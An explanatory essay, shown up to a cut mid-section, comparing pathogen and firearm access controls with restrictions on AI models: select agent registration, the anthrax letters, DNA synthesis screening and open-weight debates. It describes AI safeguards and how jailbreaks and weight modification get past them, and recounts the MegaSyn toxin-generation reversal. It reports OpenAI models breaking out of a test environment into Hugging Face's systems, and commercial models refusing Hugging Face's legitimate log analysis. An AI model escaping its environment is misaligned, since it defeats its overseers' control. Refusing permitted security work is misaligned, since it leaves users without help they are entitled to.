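# Access controls on dangerous capabilities: what restrictions on pathogens and firearms show about restricting AI models

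## What is an access control, and how can one fail?

An access control is a rule or technical barrier that determines who may obtain or use a dangerous thing, and on what conditions. A US laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria must register with the federal government, and its staff must pass an FBI records check before they handle the cultures. A licensed US gun dealer must run a background check on a buyer before handing over a rifle. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now let the public use a model but give only vetted customers its most dangerous abilities, chiefly in biology and in breaking into computers. An access control is narrower than a ban, since somebody keeps lawful access. It also differs from a safety rule, such as a requirement to wear gloves, which governs how people work once they have access.

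Governments and companies tend to choose access controls over outright bans when the dangerous thing is also useful, or "dual-use". A virus sample can be used to test a vaccine or as seed stock for a weapon, and a rifle can be used for hunting or murder. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, as *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out. This was largely a prospect in 2023, but by May 2026 the most advanced commercial models were getting good at both finding such flaws and writing code to exploit them, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

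Dual use makes screening difficult because a request seldom reveals its purpose. A criminal might ask a model for the most effective way to hack a particular network, but so might a security professional hired by the network's owner to test it. The same answer would serve both. Whether it does harm depends on context that the model's developer often lacks, which is one reason many controls depend on who is asking as well as what they ask for.

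### Four things a control can act on

A control on an *object* limits who may hold a physical item. Examples include the registration of dangerous pathogens and the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Those export controls restrict prohibited chemicals and their ingredients, but largely don't restrict published knowledge of how toxic the chemicals are. Manufacturers can also build a limit into the object itself. Commercial drones, for example, come with preset "geofences", virtual boundaries that make the drone stop and hover.

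A control on a *person* restricts access based on who they are, as a background check at a gun counter does. For AI, Anderljung and Hazell suggest "Know Your Customer" procedures like those banks use, in which a developer checks its users against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists or organisations under US export restrictions.

*Information* is harder to hold back. Researchers can decline to publish a discovery, journals can review papers for potential harm, and in extreme cases a government can place a secrecy order on a patent. Anderljung and Hazell expect such measures to be blunt but sometimes justified.

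The remaining option is to control a *service*, where a supplier does the work for the customer and so can refuse to do it. A company that makes DNA to order can check each sequence before shipping, and a developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can check each question. The supplier can also see what the customer is doing after the first transaction, which the seller of an object rarely can.

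Most working systems combine several of these. A gun dealer's check covers both a person and an object, and a developer that limits a capability to vetted biologists controls both a person and a service.

### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell call the path from a dangerous capability to its consequences the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capabilities needed for a misuse, carries it out, and causes harm. Responses follow, such as prosecution, compensation or a change in the rules. They define misuse as intentional, so the chain excludes laboratory accidents and incompetent uses of AI.

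One of their own cases shows how many separate things the acquiring step can involve. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a machine-learning program for discovering drugs, and reversed the setting that normally penalises molecules the program predicts to be toxic. Within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. An attacker would still need the ingredients, the skill and equipment to make one of these toxins, and a means of spreading it before anyone could be exposed. Doctors and police would have an attack to respond to only after that.

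Access controls act at the first step of the chain. They aim to deny a would-be attacker at least one thing the attack needs, which need not be the most novel one. In the toxin case, Anderljung and Hazell think that controls outside AI, such as requiring chemical synthesis companies to screen their orders, probably matter more than controls on the software.

Someone applying a control this early knows little about what the user will eventually do, whereas someone acting later in the chain can see what the user made and where it went. Anderljung and Hazell observe that this is why societies mostly deal with deliberate harm by catching and punishing offenders. They favour restricting capabilities where later measures are not enough, where the potential harm is large, and where the restriction can single out misuse without blocking much else. They call the balance between harm prevented and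 legitimate use lost the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Nuclear weapons are their clearest example of later measures falling short. Defence against a warhead is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who obtains the weapon.

Some controls at the acquiring step are mostly useful later. A developer that logs what its model produces, and for whom, may fail to prevent a misuse but still help the police trace it. The prospect of being traced may also deter the next attempt.

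Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the same path more finely, into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Access controls belong at diffusion, when a capability reaches its users. The paper is mainly about what society can do after that. For example, a company can counter fraudulent emails written by AI by hiding its staff's contact details, training employees to recognise the fraud, or planting false documents so that stolen files mislead the thief. None of these measures requires restricting access to the model. Bernardi and colleagues expect society to need more of them as AI becomes cheaper to develop, because governments would have to supervise a growing number of developers.

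### Served models and open-weight models

How much a developer can control access to an AI model depends on who has its *weights*, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine its output. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model and alter it.

With a *served model*, the developer keeps that file. The user sends a request over the internet to the developer's computers and receives only the answer. The developer can therefore inspect requests, filter answers, close an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes on its policy page four layers of such controls that it planned in October 2024. Access rules would vary the safeguards by customer, with vetting for partners who needed looser ones. Programs called classifiers would check requests and answers as they passed. Slower monitoring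 would examine the answers again afterwards, and a rapid-response procedure would deal with any newly discovered way past the other layers. All four layers depend on the traffic running through machines that Anthropic controls.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. The user can run it privately, adapt it, and keep it whatever the developer later decides. Open-source models, in the strict sense used in Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, also come with their training data and code. Supporters and critics of open weights agree that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Axios' *Big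 Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a sceptic about releasing the most capable models, argues that nobody can revoke or update weights after release.

Safeguards included in a downloaded model offer limited protection. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Small teams can also cheaply retrain a language model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer of an open-weight model therefore makes its main access decision once, at release. After that, other parties hold the remaining controls, such as the websites that host the files and the companies that rent out computing power.

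Some arrangements fall in between. A developer may give the weights only to approved researchers, or release a model in stages, beginning with a small group. Both still rely on the recipients not to share the weights.

### Five kinds of leak

A leak is any route by which someone the control should stop gets the capability anyway. The table lists the five kinds of leak, with an example of each.

| Kind of leak | What happens | Illustration |
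|---|---|---|
| Insider misuse | A person with authorised access uses it to do harm | A cleared laboratory worker grows bacteria for an attack |
| Diversion | The item passes from a lawful holder to someone else by theft or resale | An eligible buyer purchases a pistol for a friend with a felony conviction |
| Evasion of screening | A person gets past a check that should have stopped them | A customer gives a DNA supplier a false laboratory affiliation |
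| Substitution | A person turns to an uncontrolled alternative | A user whom one AI model refuses takes the request to another |
| Making or copying | A person produces the item without going to a controlled supplier | A hobbyist builds a gun without a serial number at home |

Some failures resemble more than one category. Buying a pistol for a friend, known as a *straw purchase*, counts here as diversion because the buyer really is eligible and passes the gun on after the check. It also resembles evasion, since the buyer usually lies at the counter. An employee who steals from the employer counts as an insider because the failure was in trusting that person.

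All five have counterparts in AI. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company reasoned that the weapons scenarios behind the standard involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a trick for defeating the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights. It therefore accepted some risk of theft by insiders in order to concentrate on preventing such tricks.

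In one case of diversion, somebody leaked Meta's Llama model online within a week of the company offering it to researchers on request, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Evasion can be as simple as rewording a request. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of an image generator that blocks violent requests but accepts one for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Workarounds that defeat a model's safeguards are called *jailbreaks*.

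In a recent case of substitution, the user had a legitimate purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial models run by their providers refused on security grounds, according to Axios, so the company used open models that it could run itself. Someone with a harmful purpose could have made the same substitution.

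Making one's own model has become cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A developer can also copy a model without its weights through *distillation*, which means training another model on its outputs. Developers use distillation routinely, as well as to appropriate other developers' work, so a rule against it raises the dual-use problem again.

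The type of leak matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Stricter vetting of laboratory staff has no effect on a person who orders DNA from abroad. If one supplier improves its screening, determined customers may just go to its competitors.

### How the analogies entered the AI debate

Laboratories that work with infectious organisms follow a scale of four *biosafety levels*. At level 1, staff wash their hands and work at open benches. At level 4, reserved for agents such as the Ebola virus, they wear pressurised suits or work through sealed cabinets, and the laboratory records everyone who enters and leaves. In September 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on this scale, which set stricter requirements for models with greater potential to cause catastrophe. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2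 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous ability but offered nothing useful beyond what a search engine would. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that could act autonomously at a low level. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 later.

Anthropic's levels followed the biosafety levels only partly from the start. Biosafety levels exist mainly to prevent accidental infection and escape, while much of ASL-3 concerned deliberate misuse and theft. In the United States, separate rules on who may possess dangerous pathogens cover the misuse and theft of pathogens. Anthropic also warned that its levels would need faster revision than biosafety levels, which are relatively stable. That proved right, and Anthropic now uses its levels only to describe the protections on existing models because it found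 fixed lists of controls too rigid for future ones. Even so, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The firearms analogy entered the AI debate through the dispute over open weights, largely as an argument against control. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an early version of the argument without mentioning guns, warning that restrictions could leave the most powerful models to groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. By the summer of 2026, supporters of open weights were using the gun slogan directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports them arguing that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", and that law-abiding people can use open models to defend themselves. The industry letter makes the self-defense argument in more measured terms, and Willison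 (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories by 2 August.

Opponents have also drawn on gun slogans. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the original slogan, "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns", and replies that governments have banned guns anyway, with great benefit to public safety. He adds that a ban on dangerous weights could reach the hosting sites and cloud companies through which most people would get or run them, but that the serious gap is suppliers and users outside US jurisdiction. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute criticizes a different slogan, that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he compares wide access to the most advanced models with handing "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion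 people on Earth and hoping that the well-meaning ones shoot better.

The maxim "only outlaws will have guns" is a claim about leaks, namely that so many dangerous people get round a ban that it disarms only the law-abiding, while the "good guy" maxim is about whether defenders gain more than attackers once a capability has spread. MacCarthy and Wroe both appeal to the record of gun control without giving figures, and there are none in their opponents' slogan either.

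## How are dangerous pathogens kept from people who would misuse them?

US law uses the term *select agents* for the pathogens and toxins that a laboratory must register to hold. They include the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, the toxin ricin, and several pathogens that attack livestock or crops. The Federal Select Agent Program keeps the list and enforces the rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together, the first mainly for threats to people and the second for threats to animals and plants. Congress built the programme in stages, largely in response to two incidents.

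### From a mail order to a national register

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. His impatient calls about the delivery made the supplier's staff suspicious, and they alerted the authorities. Police found the vials, unopened, in his car. Prosecutors could not charge him with possessing plague, because no federal law forbade it. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud over the false order and received probation.

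Congress responded with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. The Department of Health and Human Services drew up a list of agents, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register before they shipped or received anything on it. This covered mail orders like Harris's, but a laboratory that already stored anthrax and never sent or received any did not have to tell anyone.

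In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators wanted to know which laboratories held the Ames strain found in the letters, but no complete register existed.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 then made it a crime for certain categories of people to possess select agents, and for anyone to possess them in a type or quantity not justified by a peaceful purpose. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended registration from transfers to possession and use, and required the government to check the people involved. CDC published interim standards in December 2002. The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) records that the two agencies amended their rules in November 2003 to allow provisional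 certificates, which let laboratories keep working while the government finished the checks.

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported at the time that the rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions. Only 230 were registered at the end of 2024. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of institution, but the number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew between then and 2024. With fewer holders, there are fewer freezers to guard and fewer people to vet, but less research may get done.

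### From registration to renewal

A laboratory applies to the Federal Select Agent Program by listing the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors then visit to check these details. If the laboratory meets the rules, the programme issues a certificate that covers only the agents and work described. A decision can take years. In its annual report for 2024, the programme counted 15 applications under review that year, including two from 2019. It approved one of those two, and the other applicant withdrew.

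Everyone on the laboratory's list must pass a *security risk assessment*, in which the FBI searches electronic records for anything that bars a person from access under federal law. Disqualifying factors include a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, unlawful presence in the country, certain official findings of mental illness, and links to terrorism. Many of these also bar a person from having a gun. Approval lasts three years.

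The laboratory still needs permission for each shipment. The recipient must be registered, but the sender does not have to be, because a hospital may find an agent in a patient's sample and have to pass it on. Of the 231 transfers that the programme approved in 2024, 75 came from unregistered senders. Of those 75, 53 were imports and 22 were diagnostic samples.

A few kinds of experiment need separate approval, such as making an agent resistant to a drug if the resistance could make the disease harder to control. The programme received two requests for this approval in 2024, both to produce botulinum toxin with engineered DNA, and granted them.

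Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release at once. A *release* includes an agent's escape from containment equipment and a worker's exposure to it, for instance through a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal. Registration typically lasts three years, and renewal includes a comprehensive inspection. To leave the programme, a laboratory must prove that it has destroyed its agents or sent them to another registered holder.

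Stricter rules apply to *Tier 1* agents, the ones officials consider most suitable for deliberate mass harm. The agencies created this tier in a 2012 revision, published in the Federal Register as *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012). They selected 13 agents using criteria such as how easily each spreads, how small a dose infects, and whether anyone had tried to make a weapon of it. A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must assess the suitability of its staff before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards. It also needs several physical barriers around the agent and a rapid response to alarms. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organisations held Tier 1 registrations. A revision that took effect in January 2025 moved Nipah virus into the tier, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

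### What the programme's figures can show

The table gives the main figures for 2024.

| Measure | 2024 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 | 36% academic, 29% state or local government |
| People with approved access | 8,902 | The programme granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals |
| People refused | 18 | Four appealed, and none succeeded |
| Inspections | 196 | No registrations suspended or revoked |
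| Reported losses | 9 | One recovered, eight due to record-keeping |
| Reported releases | 273 | 190 from unregistered laboratories; no illnesses |
| Reported thefts | 0 | |

As of July 2026, the latest annual report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* was the 2024 report. For 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program had published only data on how quickly it issues inspection reports. It issued 164 final inspection reports that year and sent 88% within its target of 30 business days, despite a 43-day lapse in government funding that limited its work (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

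The programme also reports that since 2003 work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made no member of the public ill. This is reasonable evidence about accidents, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about attacks. If, without any programme, somebody would use a US laboratory's stock in an attack once every 25 years on average, and attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing none in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 would still be about 41%. A clean record of that length therefore can't show whether the programme prevents attacks.

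Researchers also have no similar group of unregulated laboratories to compare with regulated ones, because laboratories across the country came under the rules at about the same time. Comparing the years before and after 2003 doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either. The anthrax letters also led to a large increase in biodefence research, which put more people in contact with dangerous agents while the government was tightening access to them.

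The refusals show that the check has some effect, but not how much harm it prevents. Of the 18 people refused, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had an official finding of mental illness. None of these grounds shows that a person wanted to attack anyone. The figures also leave out anyone who never applied because they expected to fail, and any would-be attacker with a clean record who passed. The programme granted about 234 approvals for every refusal, which could mean either that the check deters bad applicants well or that there are very few of them.

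The absence of thefts is hard to interpret for a different reason. An inventory check can reveal a stolen rifle, but it can miss a stolen pathogen because bacteria and viruses multiply. Someone with access can take a tiny amount of a culture, leave the vial where it was and grow more elsewhere, and the inventory will still balance. Inventories can also wrongly suggest that a sample is missing. The Federal Select Agent Program attributes eight of the nine reported losses to record-keeping problems, such as a laboratory using up or destroying a sample without updating its inventory.

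Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases, and they provided medical monitoring or treatment to 876 people, compared with 69 at registered laboratories. Many of these exposures occur because technicians work on a sample at an open bench before anyone knows it contains a select agent, and registration can't protect a laboratory at that stage.

### The anthrax letters and the authorised insider

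The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had all the permissions he needed to work with anthrax. He worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, having decided that he acted alone.

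Part of the case was genetic. Investigators found four distinctive mutations among the spores in the letters, and collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories to look for the same four. Eight samples had them all, and the FBI traced those samples to a single flask of spores, RMR-1029, that Ivins had prepared and looked after. More than a hundred other people had access to material from the flask, so the genetics could not identify the sender. Investigators relied on circumstantial evidence for that, including the long hours Ivins spent alone in his laboratory at night shortly before the letters were posted, and a misleading sample that they claimed he had submitted.

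The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011 and found that the FBI had overstated what it showed. The council said the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Justice Department replied that its case had always depended on the evidence as a whole. The council did not examine the rest of the investigation or say whether Ivins was guilty.

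If the FBI is right about Ivins, the most lethal biological attack in recent US history was a case of insider misuse, and the main reforms that followed would not have prevented it. Fort Detrick would have registered as a lawful holder. Ivins would probably have passed the records check, since he had no criminal conviction and kept his access for several years after the checks began. If the FBI is wrong, the culprit is unknown, and nobody can say which control failed.

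Suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents address the problem more directly. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who studied Ivins's medical records reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness, which should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance had the Army known about it. But it is easier to recognise warning signs after a crime than to pick out one dangerous person among thousands. Suppose one of the 8,902 people with access in 2024 was planning an attack, and an assessment would catch such a person 90% of the time while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 89 innocent people and probably the attacker. Knowing this, managers may hesitate to act on a warning and staff may hesitate to seek treatment.

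### Live agents where nobody expected them

Three incidents in 2014 and 2015 involved no ill intent, but they put dangerous agents in places where the programme's checks did not apply.

In June 2014, staff in a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated samples with a chemical they believed would kill the anthrax bacteria in them, but they had not established that the method worked. They then passed the material to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. Some bacteria may have survived, so CDC offered monitoring or treatment to dozens of employees, and nobody fell ill.

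A few weeks later, workers clearing a cold-storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Tests showed that two still held live virus. Under an international agreement, only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia may keep smallpox. For decades, these vials had been kept outside those two laboratories and without American registration.

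The largest failure came to light in May 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland found that a supposedly dead sample of anthrax could still grow. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and then sent them out for research and for testing detection equipment. A Defense Department review that July identified 86 laboratories, in the United States and seven other countries, that had received live spores over about a decade. The review also found that Dugway's tests for surviving spores had been inadequate. CDC put the number of shipments involved at 575.

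In the CDC and Dugway cases, the access controls depended on a laboratory procedure for killing anthrax. Properly killed anthrax is no longer a select agent, so the sender needs no permission to ship it and the recipient needs neither a registration nor an FBI check. When the procedure failed, none of those checks was in place. The rules now require laboratories to validate their inactivation methods. In January 2024 the agencies proposed clarifying what counts as proper validation, among other changes, but their final rules that December dealt only with the list of agents. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) left the other proposals for separate action.

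Enforcement was also weakest against federal bodies, which were responsible for all three incidents. Gregory Demske, chief counsel to the inspector general of the health department, told Congress in July 2015 that his office had received 68 referrals from CDC since the 2002 law and had found violations in 30 of them. Violators had paid about $2.4 million in fines. No federal body had paid a fine, although five had received notices of violation.

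Forgotten collections are fairly common. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a September 2026 government notice, officials know of at least 100 occasions since 2003 when a select agent was found in a facility not registered to hold it. Sometimes a scientist had left without handing over the samples, or the label gave an obsolete name. CDC proposes a dedicated form for reporting these discoveries and an explicit duty to report them immediately, and is accepting comments until 9 November 2026. The changes should improve the count of discovered collections, but that count will still leave out collections nobody has found.

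### Agents found in nature, and the limits of a list

Most select agents also exist outside laboratories. Anthrax bacteria live in soil, plague circulates among wild rodents, and people catch tularemia, another bacterial disease on the list, from rabbits and ticks. In 2024 laboratories sent the programme 1,484 reports of select agents identified in samples. The reports to CDC included 214 of the tularemia bacterium and 12 of plague. Unregistered laboratories made 23% of the reports to CDC and 44% of those to the Department of Agriculture. An unregistered laboratory that identifies a select agent must register, pass the agent to a registered holder or destroy it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 4* also requires it to report certain agents immediately and follow up in writing within seven days. These rules do not stop a person from secretly collecting soil or castor beans.

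Registration can do little to control ricin, because the toxin comes from a common plant whose seeds, castor beans, gardeners can buy legally. In 2013 two people, acting separately, posted letters containing ricin to President Obama. Ricin had been a select agent for years, but neither of them needed a registered laboratory. Their letters killed nobody, but the programme's record of no public deaths from regulated laboratories does not measure the risk from ricin made outside them.

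An attacker can also choose a pathogen that isn't on the select agent list. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant salad bars with *Salmonella* grown from a commercially supplied culture. *Salmonella* is still not a select agent, because it rarely kills and restricting it would burden the thousands of laboratories that handle it in food and medical testing. Substitution led to a less deadly weapon in this case, and an access control that has this effect provides some benefit.

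Some evidence suggests that getting the right strain is a real obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, sprayed anthrax from a building in the city in 1993. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and later genetic tests matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines, which is nearly harmless to people. The group had also tried to obtain botulinum bacteria from soil and failed to make an effective weapon. It had money, equipment and trained scientists, so its failures suggest that a natural source is a poorer starting point than a well-described laboratory strain. But the group also had trouble with production and spraying, so the choice of strain doesn't fully explain the failures.

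Registration is most useful for pathogens that no longer exist in nature. Vaccination eradicated smallpox and rinderpest, a cattle disease, so controlling the remaining laboratory stocks came close to controlling all access to the viruses until people could order DNA to rebuild one.

The list can also lag behind events. SARS, the coronavirus that caused an international outbreak in 2003, became a select agent only in 2012. By law the agencies must review the list every two years, but the revision that took effect in January 2025 began with a request for comments in March 2020. It removed three species of *Brucella* bacteria, which were the agents that CDC-supervised laboratories most often registered in 2024, so registration figures from before and after the revision will not be directly comparable.

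The reasons for that revision show that deadliness alone isn't enough to keep an agent on the list. African horse sickness kills many of the horses it infects, but the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) explains that the virus needs biting insects to spread and that vaccines exist abroad, which makes it a poor weapon. The Department of Agriculture reasoned that an attacker using cattle brucellosis would need a high concentration of bacteria, that antibiotics treat the disease in humans, and that the controls were holding back vaccine research.

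In July 2026 the US government changed how it restricts the research it funds. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a shift from lists of pathogens to a test based on risk. The policy can apply to work on any biological agent if the work might make the agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. It can therefore cover dangerous organisms that are not yet on any list, but it leaves scientists less certain about what they may do. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation find the wording vague. The select agent list remains in force, so the United States now uses a list to decide who may hold a pathogen and a broader judgement to decide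 which experiments to fund. NIH (2026) has also proposed extending its biosafety rules, which now cover work with engineered genetic material, to all biohazards. This proposal concerns safety more than access and is open for comment until 19 October.

### Controls outside the United States

Britain also legislated after the anthrax letters. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who intends to keep or use a pathogen or toxin listed in Schedule 5 must first notify the Home Office. The police may then inspect the premises, ask who has access and require better security, and the Home Secretary can bar a particular person from access or order the holder to dispose of the material. Both the British and American systems depend on holders declaring what they have, but an American laboratory must wait for a certificate before it starts, whereas a British one has only to give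 notice.

Export controls deal with the possibility that someone refused at home will buy abroad. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the European Union, began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Its members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, including the fermenters used to grow bacteria in bulk, and each member requires exporters to get a licence for them. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This is meant to stop a buyer from moving on to the next supplier, but the commitments are not legally binding, and China and Russia are not members.

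UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every member state to ban terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to secure the materials that could be used to make them, and to control the export of those materials. Each state decides how to meet these requirements, and the resolution sets no common list of pathogens. A committee collects reports on what states have done, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

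## What changed when pathogens could be ordered as DNA?

Registering laboratories controls samples of pathogens, and for most of the twentieth century nobody could obtain a virus without a sample. Then scientists began publishing *genomes*, the complete genetic sequences of organisms, and companies began making DNA to order. A DNA sequence is a string of four kinds of chemical unit, written as A, C, G and T, so a genome is in effect a text file that anyone can copy. Researchers published the smallpox genome in the 1990s. They share genomes because other laboratories use them to design vaccines and diagnostic tests.

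DNA companies mostly serve ordinary research. A biologist uploads a gene's sequence to a supplier's website, and the supplier builds the DNA chemically and mails it, without needing a sample of the organism. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook, New York, announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from a published genome and purchased DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, treat this as demonstrating that gene synthesis was dual-use. Three years later US scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which no longer existed in living form, using sequences recovered from victims' preserved tissue. The government made the rebuilt virus a select agent, but the registration rules did not cover how a DNA company should handle an order from a stranger.

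### The horsepox synthesis

In 2017 the public learned that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed extinct in nature. Horsepox isn't known to cause serious illness in people, and the team wanted to develop it as a smallpox vaccine. They worked from a genome that other scientists had published in 2006, and bought the DNA from a commercial supplier for about $100,000.

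Poxviruses have some of the largest genomes of any viruses that infect people, many times longer than polio's. Until 2017, people could hope that this size would prevent anyone from rebuilding smallpox. That mattered because control of smallpox depended on guarding the two authorised stocks.

Evans argued that his work only confirmed what scientists had known to be possible since the polio experiment. Critics such as Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, replied that the work made smallpox easier to recreate and had little benefit, because governments already had smallpox vaccines. A World Health Organization committee noted that the work had not required exceptional knowledge or large sums of money. However, Evans had studied poxviruses for decades, so his success doesn't show how a beginner would fare.

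The supplier had no obvious reason to refuse the order, because horsepox was not a select agent and the customer was an established university laboratory with a legitimate purpose. The laboratory did not evade any check, but the episode showed what had become possible.

Rules against making smallpox already existed. A 2004 US law punishes unauthorised production of the virus with at least 25 years in prison, and the World Health Organization limits how much of the virus's genome other laboratories may hold. These rules may deter people, but they don't put anyone in a position to stop an attempt. A DNA supplier could stop one, because it sees the sequence before making the DNA.

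### Checking the sequence and the customer

*Synthesis screening* means checking DNA orders, and the customers who place them, before making or shipping the DNA. The same checks apply to orders for RNA, a related molecule that some viruses use for their genomes. DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids, and their length is counted in *nucleotides*, the units written as letters in a genetic sequence.

The sequence check looks for *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Software compares the order with a database of known organisms and finds the closest match. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US framework treated a sequence as one of concern if its closest match belonged to a select agent or, for international orders, to an agent under US export control. The framework exempted sequences that also occur in identical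 form in an unregulated organism. Without that exemption, software would flag much harmless material, because related organisms share many genes.

Suppliers have disagreed about how much to leave to the software. Government guidance in 2010 recommended looking only at the best match, whereas members of the industry's main screening body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had a person assess the full list of matches. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that scientists criticised the government's method as too limited. Officials acknowledged the criticism but said it would be difficult to write consistent rules for when a person should take a second look. Fixed rules are easier to audit than a trained reviewer's judgement, but the reviewer can notice something that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

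A match doesn't show whether an order is legitimate, because a vaccine researcher may need the same sequence as an attacker. The supplier therefore checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as Jason Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA company, describes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A good customer check should catch someone like Larry Wayne Harris, who made up a laboratory. It would do much less to stop an attacker who was a trusted scientist with a real laboratory and a plausible project, as the FBI believes Bruce Ivins was.

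Because the sequence check is tied to the select agent list, it can also miss dangerous orders that don't resemble anything on the list. AI tools add to this problem because they can design proteins that differ from natural ones. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, predicts that list-based screening will miss more AI-generated agents over time and recommends judging sequences by their function. This is harder than looking up whether a sequence comes from anthrax, because scientists do not know what many genes do and may disagree about which functions are dangerous enough to restrict.

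### From advice to a condition of funding

Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily, according to Epstein and colleagues. In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published guidance that recommended, but did not require, that suppliers check both sequences and customers.

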